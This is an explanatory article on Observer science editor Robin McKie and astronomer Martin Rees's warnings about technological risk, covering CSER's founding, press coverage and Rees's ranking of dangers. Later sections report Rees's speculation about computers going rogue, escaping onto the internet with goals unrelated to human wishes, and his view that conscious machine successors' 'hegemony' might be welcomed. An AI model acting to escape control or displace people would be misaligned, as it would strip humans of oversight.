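# Robin McKie's reporting on Martin Rees's warnings about technology and AI

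## Who Robin McKie and Martin Rees are

Robin McKie is a British journalist who spent about 40 years as science editor of The Observer, a Sunday newspaper. Martin Rees is a Cambridge cosmologist who has warned since 2003 that new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), could wreck civilisation. McKie briefly quoted him in a May 2018 feature on transhumanism, the movement to extend human lives and enhance bodies and minds with technology.

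### McKie at The Observer

McKie studied mathematics and psychology at Glasgow University but has spent much of his career on biology, medicine and the environment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Robin McKie* page lists him as science and environment editor. He has also written books on biology for general readers.

McKie's most famous story appeared on the front page on 23 February 1997. Scientists at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, had cloned a sheep from a cell of an adult animal, which most biologists had thought impossible. Griffin, the institute's assistant director, described the work in *Dolly*. The team took cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and fused each one with an egg whose genetic material they had removed. Of 277 such eggs, 29 grew well enough to implant in surrogate mothers, and one became a live lamb. The journal Nature planned to publish the result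 on Thursday 27 February and had put the news under embargo, so reporters could read about it early but could not publish their stories until the Wednesday evening. Late on the Saturday, Roslin's staff learned from two telephone calls that The Observer would run the story the next morning.

Griffin had some reason to resent this, but he wrote that McKie "had resisted taking a sensational line", while adding that he "had raised fears about human cloning". The article supports both points. In *Scientists clone adult sheep*, McKie (1997) first reported the cloning plainly, called it a triumph for British science and said it might benefit research on ageing, genetics and medicines. He then warned that someone could use the technique on humans, as in Huxley's *Brave New World* or *The Boys from Brazil*, a film about clones of Hitler. In the next paragraph, he said that British law would forbid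 human cloning and that, according to scientists, no responsible biologist would support it.

The rest of the press picked up the story at once. Roslin and its partners estimated that they answered more than 2,000 phone calls in the first week, and President Clinton gave his bioethics commission 90 days to report on the ethics of cloning. Wilson (2012) ranked the Dolly story 24th in *British journalism’s greatest ever scoops*, a list for the trade paper Press Gazette. He also wrote that McKie did not believe the science was possible when he first got the tip.

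McKie looked back on the job in The Guardian's April 2025 podcast *What 40 years as Observer science editor has taught Robin McKie*. He talked about how the discovery of DNA's structure changed science and what he learned about misinformation from the HIV/AIDS pandemic. He also discussed cold fusion and the millennium bug, two stories that fell short of their publicity. In 1989, two chemists claimed to have produced on a laboratory bench the kind of nuclear reaction that powers the sun, but other laboratories could not reliably repeat it. The millennium bug was a fear that computers storing the year as two digits would fail when 1999 gave way to 2000. There was no general breakdown, though people still argue over whether the fear was unfounded or engineers had fixed the software in time. Neither story concerns AI, and McKie's views on them don't show what he thinks of Rees's warnings.

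### Rees's posts, and how a cosmologist came to the subject

Rees made his name in astrophysics. Quanta Magazine's *On the Best Use of Science to Safeguard Humanity* (2018) reported that he had published more than 500 papers since the 1960s. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Michele Dougherty becomes first female Astronomer Royal* credited him with advancing the understanding of black holes, galaxy formation, the early universe and quasars, the very bright cores of distant galaxies. He was president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from 2005 to 2010. He is a former Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and a crossbencher (a member with no party allegiance) in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament.

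Newspapers most often identify Rees as Astronomer Royal, a title he held from 1995 to 2025. The Crown created the post in 1675 in the hope of finding a way to determine longitude at sea. It is now an honorary role for a prominent astronomer, according to *STFC’s Executive Chair appointed as new Astronomer Royal*, an announcement from the state research funder UKRI. The space physicist Michele Dougherty succeeded Rees when he retired, as the UK government's *Astronomer Royal* (2025) announced that July. The title gives its holder no special authority on viruses or computers. Rees acknowledged the limits of his expertise in a talk that the New Statesman (2014) printed, where he admitted to straying far from his "comfort zone" and said he spoke as a "citizen scientist" and a worried member of the human race.

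In an essay for Times Higher Education, Rees granted that cosmology might seem an odd place from which to address practical problems on Earth, but he argued that it gives a longer view of time. Most educated people now accept that evolution took billions of years to produce them, yet many still picture humanity as the end of the process, whereas a cosmologist knows that even longer spans lie ahead. In a lecture, *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (2021), he compared the present with the age of the cathedral builders, who thought the world might end within a thousand years and still began buildings they would not live to see finished. People today, he said, know that the planet has billions of years to come and that its fate depends on them.

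Rees's second argument concerns hazard rather than stakes. He often says that the Earth has existed for 45 million centuries and that this is the first in which one species, ours, poses the main threats. He told WNYC Studios, the New York radio producer, that an asteroid impact is no more likely now than it was for the Neanderthals. Humanity has a long record of surviving natural dangers, but no such record with engineered viruses and powerful computers. In an interview for Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny* (2017), he added that the world is now so interconnected that a disaster in one region would probably spread to others.

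Of these two arguments, only the one about time really draws on Rees's own field. It concerns how much humanity could lose, but it doesn't help estimate the probability that a laboratory will release a plague or that a machine will escape control. He needs biologists and computer scientists for that, which partly explains why he later helped to found a research centre instead of only writing more books.

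Rees's *Our Final Century*, published in 2003 and in paperback the next year, surveyed for general readers the things that might destroy or cripple civilisation, from asteroids and disease to scientific experiments gone wrong. His British publisher deleted the question mark he had put after the title. The American publisher renamed the book *Our Final Hour* because, Rees joked in the talk that the New Statesman printed, "Americans seek instant gratification". Both published titles therefore make doom sound more certain than his original did.

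*On the Future: Prospects for Humanity* followed fifteen years later, in 2018, a gap the interviewer noted in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*. The book covers humanity's prospects on Earth and in space, a subject Rees also discussed in the Carnegie Council's 2018 podcast *On the Future*.

### The Cambridge centre

Between the two books, Rees helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, the philosopher Huw Price (2013) traced the idea to a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped to create Skype. They shared a taxi in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011, when Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. Tallinn told him that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price was not persuaded that things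 were quite so bad, and noted that Tallinn is not always so gloomy, but he was impressed that someone from the industry took the danger seriously and spent his time on reducing it.

Price already knew Rees, who was then Master of Trinity, and thought he could act as a "catalyst" between the two men and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at the college, and the three agreed to work together. They had different concerns. AI had drawn in Tallinn, and through him Price, who remarked in the essay that biotechnology gets most attention in Rees's work. But all three believed that universities neglected the whole subject. Rees told io9, a science and science-fiction site, that academics mostly ignored such risks or dismissed them outright.

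CSER's founding date is somewhat unclear. A case study in the REF, the official assessment of research at British universities, gives November 2012, when the founders presented their plan to the press. They had advisers and a website then, but no staff. According to CSER's *About us* page, the first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, and the team then grew to fourteen.

The "existential risk" in the centre's name is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, defined it in nearly those terms in a set of interviews for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the centre's funders. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm to civilisation from which humanity could still recover. In the same interviews, Price illustrated the difference with an engineered virus. If someone released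 a virus that caused a pandemic and killed millions of people, that would be a catastrophe, but the species and its civilisation would survive. Suppose instead that the virus attacked every species of grass. Wheat, rice and maize are all grasses, so most of the world's food supply would fail, and civilisation might never recover.

Price did not want his researchers to separate the two kinds of danger too sharply in their daily work, since many of the same people study both. Rees is even less strict about the distinction. When the interviewer asked him to define existential risk, he said he did not want to "go into semantics too much" and spoke of a "catastrophic setback to civilization", which could fit either definition above. This matters when reading his newspaper interviews, because his often-repeated fifty-fifty estimate, at least as he put it to Vision, is for a severe setback and not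 extinction.

### "Terminator" coverage

The University of Cambridge's press release of November 2012 named biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI as dangers. Most of the coverage over the next few days reduced this list to AI. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the killer robot from the *Terminator* films, though its second sentence mentioned biotechnology and climate change. HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon* did much the same, and wrongly described Rees as a former Astronomer Royal, thirteen years before he left the post. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots taking* (2012) said the centre would study robots taking over the world "Terminator style". Legge's *Will machines kill mankind?* (2012), in the Independent, discussed only intelligent machines.

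A reader of the online forum LessWrong tried to measure the effect by checking 16 news stories in the thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films, and eleven mentioned *Terminator* in the text. Only New Scientist's report had no such picture and no reference to the films' star or to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The proportions mean little, because this was one person's count of a few stories when Google News listed 119 sources. The New Scientist piece did differ, though. Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, discussed escaped robots alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change, and quoted Rees on threats "stemming from human activity". The Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) also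 left robots out of its headline.

Reporters were not solely to blame for this. The university's own release began with I. J. Good, the mathematician who in 1965 predicted an "ultra-intelligent machine". Most of the release covered Price and Tallinn on AI, with a single paragraph on how Rees joined them. A project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who knew the founders' plans, wrote in the LessWrong thread that they had run a deliberate media campaign. Reporters who led with AI were following the material they had. But they added the malevolent robot themselves, which misrepresented the idea. Price feared "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us", and the BBC printed that quote under its picture of a machine built to kill.

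Even people who wanted to avoid the image found it hard to do so. In *Robot wars* (2012), the technology columnist Wendy Grossman complained that everyone had picked "KILLER ROBOTS" out of a list of threats. She then described a radio discussion that week in which she and the other guests had done the same, although she thought synthetic biology was a much more immediate danger. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post by the Oxford Uehiro Centre on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, suggested that staid old Cambridge worrying about wild futures makes a good story, which editors illustrate with a familiar picture of a robot and other outlets copy. Its more serious complaint was that readers see the robot, dismiss the subject as silly and never ask whether the risk is real.

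Rees took it with good humour. In a WNYC Studios interview that opened with a clip from *The Terminator*, he said that the story had "all the ingredients of a good story" and that the response to a big newspaper article about the centre had been more positive than he expected. But he agreed with his interviewer that the likelihood of a disaster has little to do with how much coverage it gets. He wanted academics to work out which dangers deserved attention, as a counterweight to "the most journalistically appealing risks, which may be the least probable ones".

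## What McKie reported Rees as saying, compared with other interviews

In McKie's 2018 feature, *No death and an enhanced life: Is the future transhuman?*, Rees talks about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The feature also discusses AI, but there McKie reports the views of other people.

### The transhumanism feature

McKie wrote the piece because Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine*, a book about people in the transhumanist movement, had won the Wellcome Book Prize the week before. The Guardian's *To Be a Machine by Mark O'Connell review* (2017) had described one of these people, Tim Cannon, a programmer who implanted a device the size of a pack of cards in his arm without anaesthetic. McKie began with O'Connell's summary of the movement's aims, which go as far as merging with machines, and then asked whether anyone should want this.

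McKie's first test case came from sport. Blay Whitby, an AI expert at Sussex University, told him that sprinters on carbon-fibre blades would soon be able to beat sprinters with natural legs. Whitby expected some athletes to ask surgeons to remove healthy limbs to gain this advantage, and said he would refuse if such a request came before an ethics committee he sat on. Kevin Warwick of Coventry University, who works in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, disagreed. He saw nothing wrong with replacing imperfect parts of the body with better ones, and had experimented on himself. One implant let him sense ultrasound, and another connected his nervous system to a computer so that he could move a robot hand in England from New York and feel what it touched.

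Whitby admitted that the line is hard to draw. Parents can already put a small child through daily tennis training until she has the muscles and skeleton of a champion, and it isn't obvious why an implant would be worse.

McKie then discussed cryonics. Most of the technology transhumanists hope for doesn't exist yet, so some plan to have their bodies stored in liquid nitrogen until it does. McKie named the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and the investor Peter Thiel as backers. The largest store, run by the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona, held more than 100 bodies.

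Rees was doubtful about cryonics. He recalled telling some Californian enthusiasts who once interviewed him that he would "rather end my days in an English churchyard than a Californian refrigerator". They called him a "deathist". He also objected on moral grounds that people who freeze themselves would burden a later generation with looking after them once they thawed, and he thought it unclear how much consideration they would deserve.

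This objection matters only if cryonics works, since a body that nobody can revive needs little care. It concerns fairness between generations, and Rees made it without estimating whether revival is possible. An enthusiast could answer that the frozen might pay for their care in advance, or that a society able to revive them could afford to house them. Rees explained his reason more fully in *On the Future*, published later in 2018. He wrote that people might feel they should be kind to the revived, as they should be to refugees, but that refugees have been forced from their homes, whereas the frozen would have chosen to impose themselves.

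The churchyard story is also in the book, in almost the same words. Rees evidently had it ready to use, so its appearance in the feature doesn't show that he and McKie talked at length about technology, let alone about AI.

McKie turned to AI immediately after the passage on Rees. He reported that Kurzweil and his followers expect a turning point around 2030, when biotechnology will allow humans to unite with genuinely intelligent computers. In their view, the combined mind could then upload itself to any machine powerful enough to run it. McKie called these goals remote and, for many people, very fanciful. He then gave Elon Musk's view that humans must merge with machines to improve their intellect, or AI will make them redundant.

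Musk's argument is the closest the feature comes to a warning about AI. He assumes that machines will overtake unaided humans and proposes enhancement as the defence. McKie attributed the argument to Musk alone, but a hurried reader could connect it with Rees, who is the best-known sceptic in the piece, speaks just before this passage and has warned about AI elsewhere.

The rest of the feature is mostly about who would benefit. Critics fear that only the rich could afford enhancement, while transhumanists reply that mobile phones were once a luxury too. Whitby pointed to the harm done by groups that believed themselves superior, and said that enhanced people really would be superior. Kianoush Nazarpour led work at Newcastle University on an artificial hand that could assess an object and choose its own grip. His more immediate worries were whether the hand would belong to the wearer or the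 National Health Service, and who would be responsible if the wearer committed a crime with it. Andy Miah, a bioethicist at Salford University, was more favourable and thought transhumanism worth taking seriously because it makes people ask which human limits are really fixed.

Nazarpour's second question concerns a machine that makes decisions, but it is about legal responsibility and has little to do with catastrophe. None of the four academics discussed a machine escaping human control.

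Rees had views on the feature's main subject that McKie did not report. In 2022 the New Statesman quoted him as expecting a "transition from flesh and blood towards electronic entities", and said this seemed likely to come this century. That is much closer to Kurzweil's picture of the future than the churchyard remark suggests. Someone who knew Rees only from McKie's feature would mistake him for a traditionalist who finds such ideas slightly absurd.

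### The Observer, The Guardian and the question of who wrote what

The owner of The Guardian, a daily paper, also owned The Observer, a Sunday paper, from 1993 to 2025, and the two shared a website for most of that time. Observer articles therefore had Guardian web addresses, and people who found them online often took them for Guardian articles. The Guardian web address for McKie's feature includes the date 6 May 2018, which was a Sunday and so fits The Observer.

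The confusion extends to Rees's own centre, CSER. Its notice about Ian Tucker's (2019) interview in the *Observer* has "Observer" in the heading but credits the "Observer/Guardian newspaper" in the first line. At least three journalists have quoted Rees on the papers' shared website: Simon Hattenstone in 2003, McKie in 2018 and Tucker in 2019. McKie was the Observer's science editor, so readers would expect his name on an interview with the Astronomer Royal and might credit him with Tucker's.

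No full interview by McKie with Rees about AI has been found, nor has a second McKie article quoting him on the subject. Spring 2003, when *Our Final Century* appeared, would be a natural time for either. The review site BrothersJudd has a long list of articles by and about Rees that includes Hattenstone's interview, The Guardian's review of the book and a BBC profile headed "Prophet of doom?", but nothing by McKie. The list is far from complete, so this is weak evidence that neither exists.

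McKie and Rees have also both commented on space exploration. Rees has argued for years that it should be left to robots and privately funded adventurers. McKie wrote an essay for the fortieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, which Physics Today summarised in *Robin McKie on the fallen dream that was the Moon landings* (2009). According to the summary, McKie argued that the landings marked the end of the dream of space, not its beginning. The summary doesn't mention Rees, AI or technological risk.

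### What Rees told other journalists

Hattenstone's interview, *The end of the world as we know it (maybe)*, ran in The Guardian on 24 April 2003. Its introductory line gave Rees's opinion that civilisation will be lucky to survive the century, but named no particular danger.

Other coverage that year was more specific. Beasley (2003), in *British Scientist Puts Odds for Apocalypse at 50-50*, a report for the news agency Reuters, opened with an engineered pathogen, a supervolcano and a physics experiment gone wrong. She then listed Rees's biggest threats as nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses, "rogue machines" and genetic engineering that could change human character. Beasley added that any of the four could come from an innocent mistake or from one malevolent person, which puts the blame on human beings even though "rogue machines" sounds like loss of control.

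By 2018 the emphasis on small groups was stronger. Appleyard (2018), in *The Sunday Times interviews Martin Rees*, quoted Rees as expecting a "bumpy ride" through the century because a growing population puts pressure on the environment and new technology would let small groups or individuals do harm across the world. "The global village will have its village idiots," Rees said. He also expected the power of new technology to force governments to trade security against liberty.

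AI takes up half a sentence in this account. Appleyard remarked that nobody can set off an atom bomb in a kitchen, but that people can carry out cyber-attacks, "fiddle with artificial intelligence" or cook up new viruses. The concern is misuse. Rees may well have said something similar, since the remark leads directly into his point about small groups, but the words are Appleyard's and cannot be quoted as Rees's.

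In Tucker's interview a year later, Rees explained why he worried so much about misuse. When Tucker asked whether climate change was his greatest concern, Rees replied that over the next 10 or 20 years he was most worried about the misuse of cyber-technology and biotechnology. He said the difficulty was enforcement. Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping to nuclear agreements because nuclear work needs large, conspicuous, purpose-built facilities. Work on viruses or malicious software does not, so he expected rules on it to fare more like drug and tax laws, which governments worldwide enforce with little success.

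Rees gave Tucker two examples of how damage might spread. One was a cyber-attack on an electricity grid, where he said the loss of lighting would be the least of the problems. He said that, according to a 2012 American defence report, such an attack by another state on the eastern United States grid would merit a nuclear response. The other was a pandemic, in which he thought hospitals would be overwhelmed and social order would break down before 1% of the population had fallen ill. When Tucker asked whether the danger came from rogue individuals or rogue states, Rees said it came from both, and from "error as well as terror".

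Tucker also asked about AI, but CSER left that answer out of the extract on its website. The extract covers climate, viruses and computer attacks, so anyone who reads only that could easily conclude that AI never came up.

In a second *Sunday Times* interview, Wells (2019) asked Rees how people would live in the future. He talked about students' rooms, electronic books and the price of housing, then predicted that robots would take over factory jobs and routine legal work, with no suggestion that this would be a disaster. By contrast, *Vox interviews Martin Rees* (Illing, 2018) introduced Rees through the danger to civilisation and described his biggest fear as humanity's enhanced technological capacity, a phrase broad enough to include AI without singling it out.

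### What the quotations can and cannot show

Much of the difference between these interviews comes from the questions. Wells asked about daily life, and Rees answered about work. CSER also posted a summary of a podcast whose host asked Rees why he considers AI one of the foremost existential risks. Because the host had already ranked AI that highly, a long answer would show that Rees was willing to discuss the danger, but not that he would have put it first unprompted. His reply to Tucker is better evidence of his priorities, because Tucker had suggested climate change and Rees named something else.

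Quoted remarks in McKie's feature show that Rees disliked the idea of cryonics and thought it unfair to later generations, at least at the time. We can't infer anything from his silence on AI there, because McKie may not have asked him about it or may have cut the answer. Remarks that Rees repeated to different interviewers are better evidence of a lasting view. He spoke to both Appleyard and Tucker, a year apart and for different newspapers, about small groups doing worldwide harm, so it seems safe to treat that as a settled concern.

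Most of the errors come from paraphrase. Beasley called an accident in a physics laboratory the biggest "bioerror", though Rees uses that word for the accidental release of a dangerous organism. Paraphrase has changed Rees's fifty-fifty estimate of a severe setback even more. Beasley reported even odds of an "apocalyptic disaster", up from 20% a century earlier. Illing wrote that Rees gave civilisation a 50-50 chance of surviving the century. In the podcast summary that CSER posted, human beings have a 50% chance of surviving past 2100, which turns a forecast of catastrophe into one of possible extinction.

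## Where Rees himself placed AI among the dangers

All these versions come from one sentence in *Our Final Century*, where Rees put the odds at "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive to the end of the century. Tickell (2003) quoted it in his Times Higher Education review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, and wondered whether Rees was right, since he himself had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense.

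### What the fifty-fifty estimate means

The sentence is about a civilisation, which can end even if people survive. Tickell counted about 30 urban societies since the last ice age, and only the present one is left.

The publisher added to the confusion with the British subtitle, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, which Tickell thought was there to make readers' hair stand on end. When Vision asked Rees in *Our Fragile Future* whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no. He meant a 50% chance that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought it unlikely that "everyone is going to be wiped out". He was firmer in 2018, when he told Undark it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out". His interviewer nonetheless wrote in the introduction that Rees once gave humanity "only a marginal chance" of surviving the century.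 Salon made the same mistake in its 2018 headline, *British astrophysicist warns humanity has 50 percent chance of surviving*. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, quoted the original sentence correctly, but again under a headline about humanity.

A risk spread over a century is easier to picture as a yearly one. If the risk of disaster is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all 97 years from 2003 to 2100 is (1 − p)^97. If that equals one half, p is about 0.7%. Dividing 50% by 97 gives about 0.5%, which is too low because civilisation would then have a 60% chance of reaching 2100. The 20% that Beasley reported for a hundred years earlier comes to about 0.2% a year, so on these figures the yearly danger had roughly tripled.

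Rees expected technology to become more dangerous, which would put more of the risk in the later years. Even if the risk were spread evenly, civilisation would have had about an 85% chance of getting from 2003 to 2026 without such a disaster, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against him.

In 2017 Rees told Vision that the risk between then and the end of the century was at least 50%. Over the remaining 83 years, that comes to about 0.8% a year, so repeating his old number implied a slightly higher yearly risk. He probably didn't mean to be that exact, since he began the same answer by saying "we can't really calculate it". The estimate is his judgement of how worried to be and isn't based on a model.

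### Pressure on the planet and power in few hands

Rees (2017), in *Curtains For Us All?*, a talk for the website Edge, looked back on the 2003 book and divided its concerns into two classes. The first is the harm that a growing and more demanding population does to the climate and other species, unintentionally, through the ordinary actions of billions of people. The second is the power that technology gives to small groups or individuals, in a world so connected that the damage spreads. He considered this the most distinctive part of the book and thought it had "stood the test of time quite well".

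Rees (2003) described the danger from individuals most vividly in his Times Higher Education essay, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*. He imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", so that one person's irrationality or mistake could kill everyone. He doubted that the world could reach that point, because such a state might be too unstable to arise, just as nobody can build a very tall house of cards. Long before technology could destroy everyone, he wrote, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks. If nobody could stop such attacks from recurring, society might decay and go backwards.

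Rees forecast the fall of a civilisation and not the end of the species because, on this argument, technology would wreck the society that develops it before becoming powerful enough to wipe out humanity. The argument works best for tools that become available gradually and to many people. A single very capable machine might become that powerful without first causing a collapse, but Rees did not discuss that case in the essay, where the new dangers he named were biological and "cyber".

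### Asteroids, nuclear war and climate change

Rees has given enough figures elsewhere to rank the older dangers roughly. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, a talk printed in the New Statesman, Rees (2014) put asteroids near the bottom. A body a few kilometres across hits the Earth about once in ten million years. He still thought the risk justified spending a billion dollars a year, using the insurers' method of multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. He did not show his working, but the sum is reasonable. A one-in-ten-million yearly chance of killing the seven billion people then alive equals an average of 700 deaths a year, so a billion dollars comes to about $1.4 million a life.

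Nuclear war ranks far higher. Rees reckoned that during the Cold War the yearly risk of thermonuclear destruction was about 10,000 times the risk from asteroids, or about 0.1%. In the same passage he also quoted President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of disaster in the Cuban missile crisis were "between one in three and evens". A one-in-three chance in that crisis alone, averaged over 40 years of Cold War, is about 1% a year. The two yearly figures differ by a factor of ten, so they give only a rough idea of the danger. Rees himself would not have accepted even a one-in-six chance of such a war, even if the alternative was certain Soviet dominance of Western Europe.

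By 2014 Rees thought the threat of tens of thousands of hydrogen bombs had receded for the time being. He still thought a few nuclear weapons might be used in a regional war or by terrorists, and that new superpowers might face each other later in the century. Nuclear war belongs to neither of his two classes, because only a government could start one on a large scale. He uses it mainly to gauge how bad the newer dangers could be.

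Rees called climate change "long-term and insidious". He accepted that there was little risk of a climate catastrophe before 2050, so how high it ranks depends on how much one cares about people who will be alive after that. In Powell's Harvard Gazette interview, *Crunch Time for the Human Race*, he explained this through the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a future cost for each year until it occurs. At 5%, which Rees cited as a standard commercial rate, $100 of damage in 80 years counts for about $2 today. He preferred a much lower rate, because a baby born now may still be alive in the next century.

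### Why viruses and cyber-attacks came before AI

Rees ranked engineered disease first, largely because he expected it soon. In *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, a lecture he gave in Bath in February 2017, he put the accidental or deliberate release of a dangerous organism within 10 or 15 years, a danger he took seriously enough to bet on. He came to AI only when he turned to 2050 and later. He kept this order in a House of Lords address in February 2019, where he put both biotechnology and cyber-attacks in the nearer period.

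Rees had evidence that the biological techniques already existed. In 2012, research groups in Wisconsin and the Netherlands showed that it was surprisingly easy to make an influenza virus both more virulent and more transmissible, and in 2014 the American government stopped funding such experiments. In the 1970s, when scientists first learned to combine DNA from different organisms, leading biologists met at Asilomar in California, agreed on limits and kept to them. But the field is now worldwide and under commercial pressure, which adds to the enforcement problem he described to Tucker.

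Rees's "worst nightmare" is an ecological fanatic who believes that there are too many human beings and would use germ weapons without caring who died. People who want to reassure him say that governments and terrorists avoid such weapons because they can't control whom they kill, and he granted this for anyone with a definite political aim. In the Edge talk he admitted that such a fanatic was unlikely, but put this "number one on my list of not entirely unrealistic scares".

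Rees also told Tucker he feared that full hospitals would lead to social breakdown, because modern patients would know that a treatment existed and that they weren't getting it. In the Middle Ages, by contrast, English villages kept going when the Black Death killed half their people.

The experts Rees relied on disagreed about whether AI was worth worrying about yet. In the 2014 lecture, he cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, who thought the field already needed guidelines, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought the dangers were too remote to worry about. Rees did not take a side. He ranked AI lower mostly because he was unsure when it would become dangerous, and a shorter timescale would move it up the list.

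Rees also treated AI and cyber-attack as overlapping dangers. In 2017 he called "AI and cyber" one threat, because he expected attackers to exploit more powerful software and a world full of connected devices. He told Powell that cyber, AI and biotechnology were all hard to control because they need only "small, widely dispersed facilities". That is fair for running a finished program, but training the largest AI models takes huge data centres, which are about as hard to hide as nuclear plants.

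### Why rare disasters get too little attention

Rees thinks people worry too much about air crashes, traces of carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, and too little about disasters that haven't happened yet. His maxim is that "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable". Politicians respond to the press and their inboxes, and few people write to them about disasters that have never occurred.

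The case for studying such events is the same as the case for insurance. In the 2014 lecture, Rees said that researchers would earn their keep if they reduced the probability of a catastrophe "by one in the sixth decimal place". He also borrowed an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked how much worse it would be to kill everyone than to kill 90% of humanity. The answer is about a tenth worse if we count only deaths, but incomparably worse if we also count the people who would never be born. Rees said that those who accept the second view should give extinction more attention than its low probability suggests.

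Rees did not place AI among the dangers that could wipe out humanity. After describing climate change, engineered viruses and a computer that might turn on its makers, he said that environmental damage and the unintended consequences of technology could cause catastrophic setbacks but "wouldn't wipe us all out". When he asked what could, he turned to physics and the fear that a particle accelerator might convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. He had helped to answer this fear himself by pointing out that cosmic rays collide at higher energies in nature without doing such harm. Even so, he would have been uncomfortable assuring a congressional committee that the chance of being wrong was below one in a billion, because the theory at those energies is shaky.

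Rees's confidence that technology won't kill everyone is hard to reconcile with his statement a few minutes later that there were "zero grounds for confidence" that humanity could survive the worst of future technology. Perhaps he thought humanity could survive the dangers he could describe, but was less sure about the ones he couldn't.

### Jobs, unexplained decisions and runaway machines

Rees's most confident claim about AI concerns work. Besides the factory jobs and routine legal work he mentioned to Wells, he expects machines to take over much retail work, accountancy, medical diagnosis and even some surgery. Plumbers and gardeners should keep their jobs longer, because their tasks vary and machines are clumsy in unfamiliar surroundings. The robots' owners would become very rich, so he told Vision that the money "earned by the robots" should pay for large numbers of secure, dignified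 jobs caring for the young and the old. That amounts to a tax on robots or their owners, though he speaks of redistribution and doesn't say how a government would collect it. He prefers these jobs to a universal income because he thinks people are better off doing useful work than receiving a handout.

Rees's next worry is about AI decisions that nobody can explain. In the 2019 address he said that engineers can't always trace a fault in an AI system. Someone sent to prison, recommended for surgery or refused credit by an algorithm would expect to know the reasons and be able to contest them. He thought people would be entitled to feel uneasy even with compelling evidence that the machine made better decisions on average. This argument is about fairness to individuals, and it would hold even if AI never caused a catastrophe. Dependence on electricity grids, supply chains and financial networks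 is a separate danger, because the failure of one could bring down a whole society.

Rees mostly asks questions about machines that escape control. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) asked whether robots would "remain docile" or go rogue. He wrote that a computer that developed a mind of its own and got into the internet could manipulate the rest of the world, and that its goals might be "utterly orthogonal to human wishes", meaning unrelated to them but not necessarily hostile. He used almost the same words in 2014 and 2017, and gave no probability in any of these texts. He also imagined a computer so capable that whoever controlled it could dominate international finance and strategy. That fear is about human power, because the machine does what its owner wants.

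### Inorganic successors

Rees is much surer that electronic minds will eventually outdo biological ones. In the 2015 essay he argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of a living brain, and that computers have no such limits. Electronic minds also don't need an atmosphere, so they could build and think on a far larger scale in space. He placed himself among the cautious people who expected these changes to take centuries, not decades, but thought the difference hardly mattered when the Sun has another six billion years to burn. In this long view, human thought would be "a transient and primitive precursor" to that of machines. He later applied the same idea to extraterrestrial life in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, which suggests that the human kind of intelligence may be only a brief phase.

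Rees expects the change to begin away from Earth. A few adventurers may settle on Mars by 2100. They would be badly adapted to the planet and out of reach of regulators, so they would have the motive and the freedom to redesign themselves with genetic engineering and implants. Their descendants might become a new species and perhaps stop being flesh and blood. He wants governments to restrict these techniques on Earth but wishes the pioneers good luck.

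For Rees, whether the result would be good depends on whether the machines are conscious. He told Undark that a future of unfeeling machines would seem bleak, because nobody would value their experiences as they value human ones. If the machines were conscious, "we should surely welcome the prospect of their future hegemony". In 2015 he had been readier to treat them as conscious, writing that people would have no more reason to call such robots zombies than to call one another zombies. A reviewer for the New Statesman found him "strangely enervated" about being replaced, and quoted his hope that the next civilisation might achieve "unimaginable advances".

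Rees would not call the replacement of humanity by machines an existential catastrophe, at least if it came slowly and left conscious successors, though many people would, even if the machines were happy. In 2003 he wrote that the coming generations might destroy life's "human and posthuman future", so posthumans were part of what he wanted to protect. He fears machines escaping control but welcomes conscious successors, and he doesn't settle what to think if conscious machines took over quickly and against people's wishes.

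### What changed after 2003

AI has become more prominent in Rees's warnings since 2003, though his estimate for civilisation has barely changed. Yetman lists AI among the threats in the 2003 book, alongside quantum supercomputing and nanotechnology, but Rees left it out of his essay introducing the book in Times Higher Education. By 2017 he took it much more seriously. He said in the Edge talk that earlier waves of enthusiasm in the 1960s and 1990s had faded, but "this time it is different" because companies were pouring money into the field. When *On the Future* appeared in 2018, he was regularly naming AI together with biotechnology and cyber-attacks.

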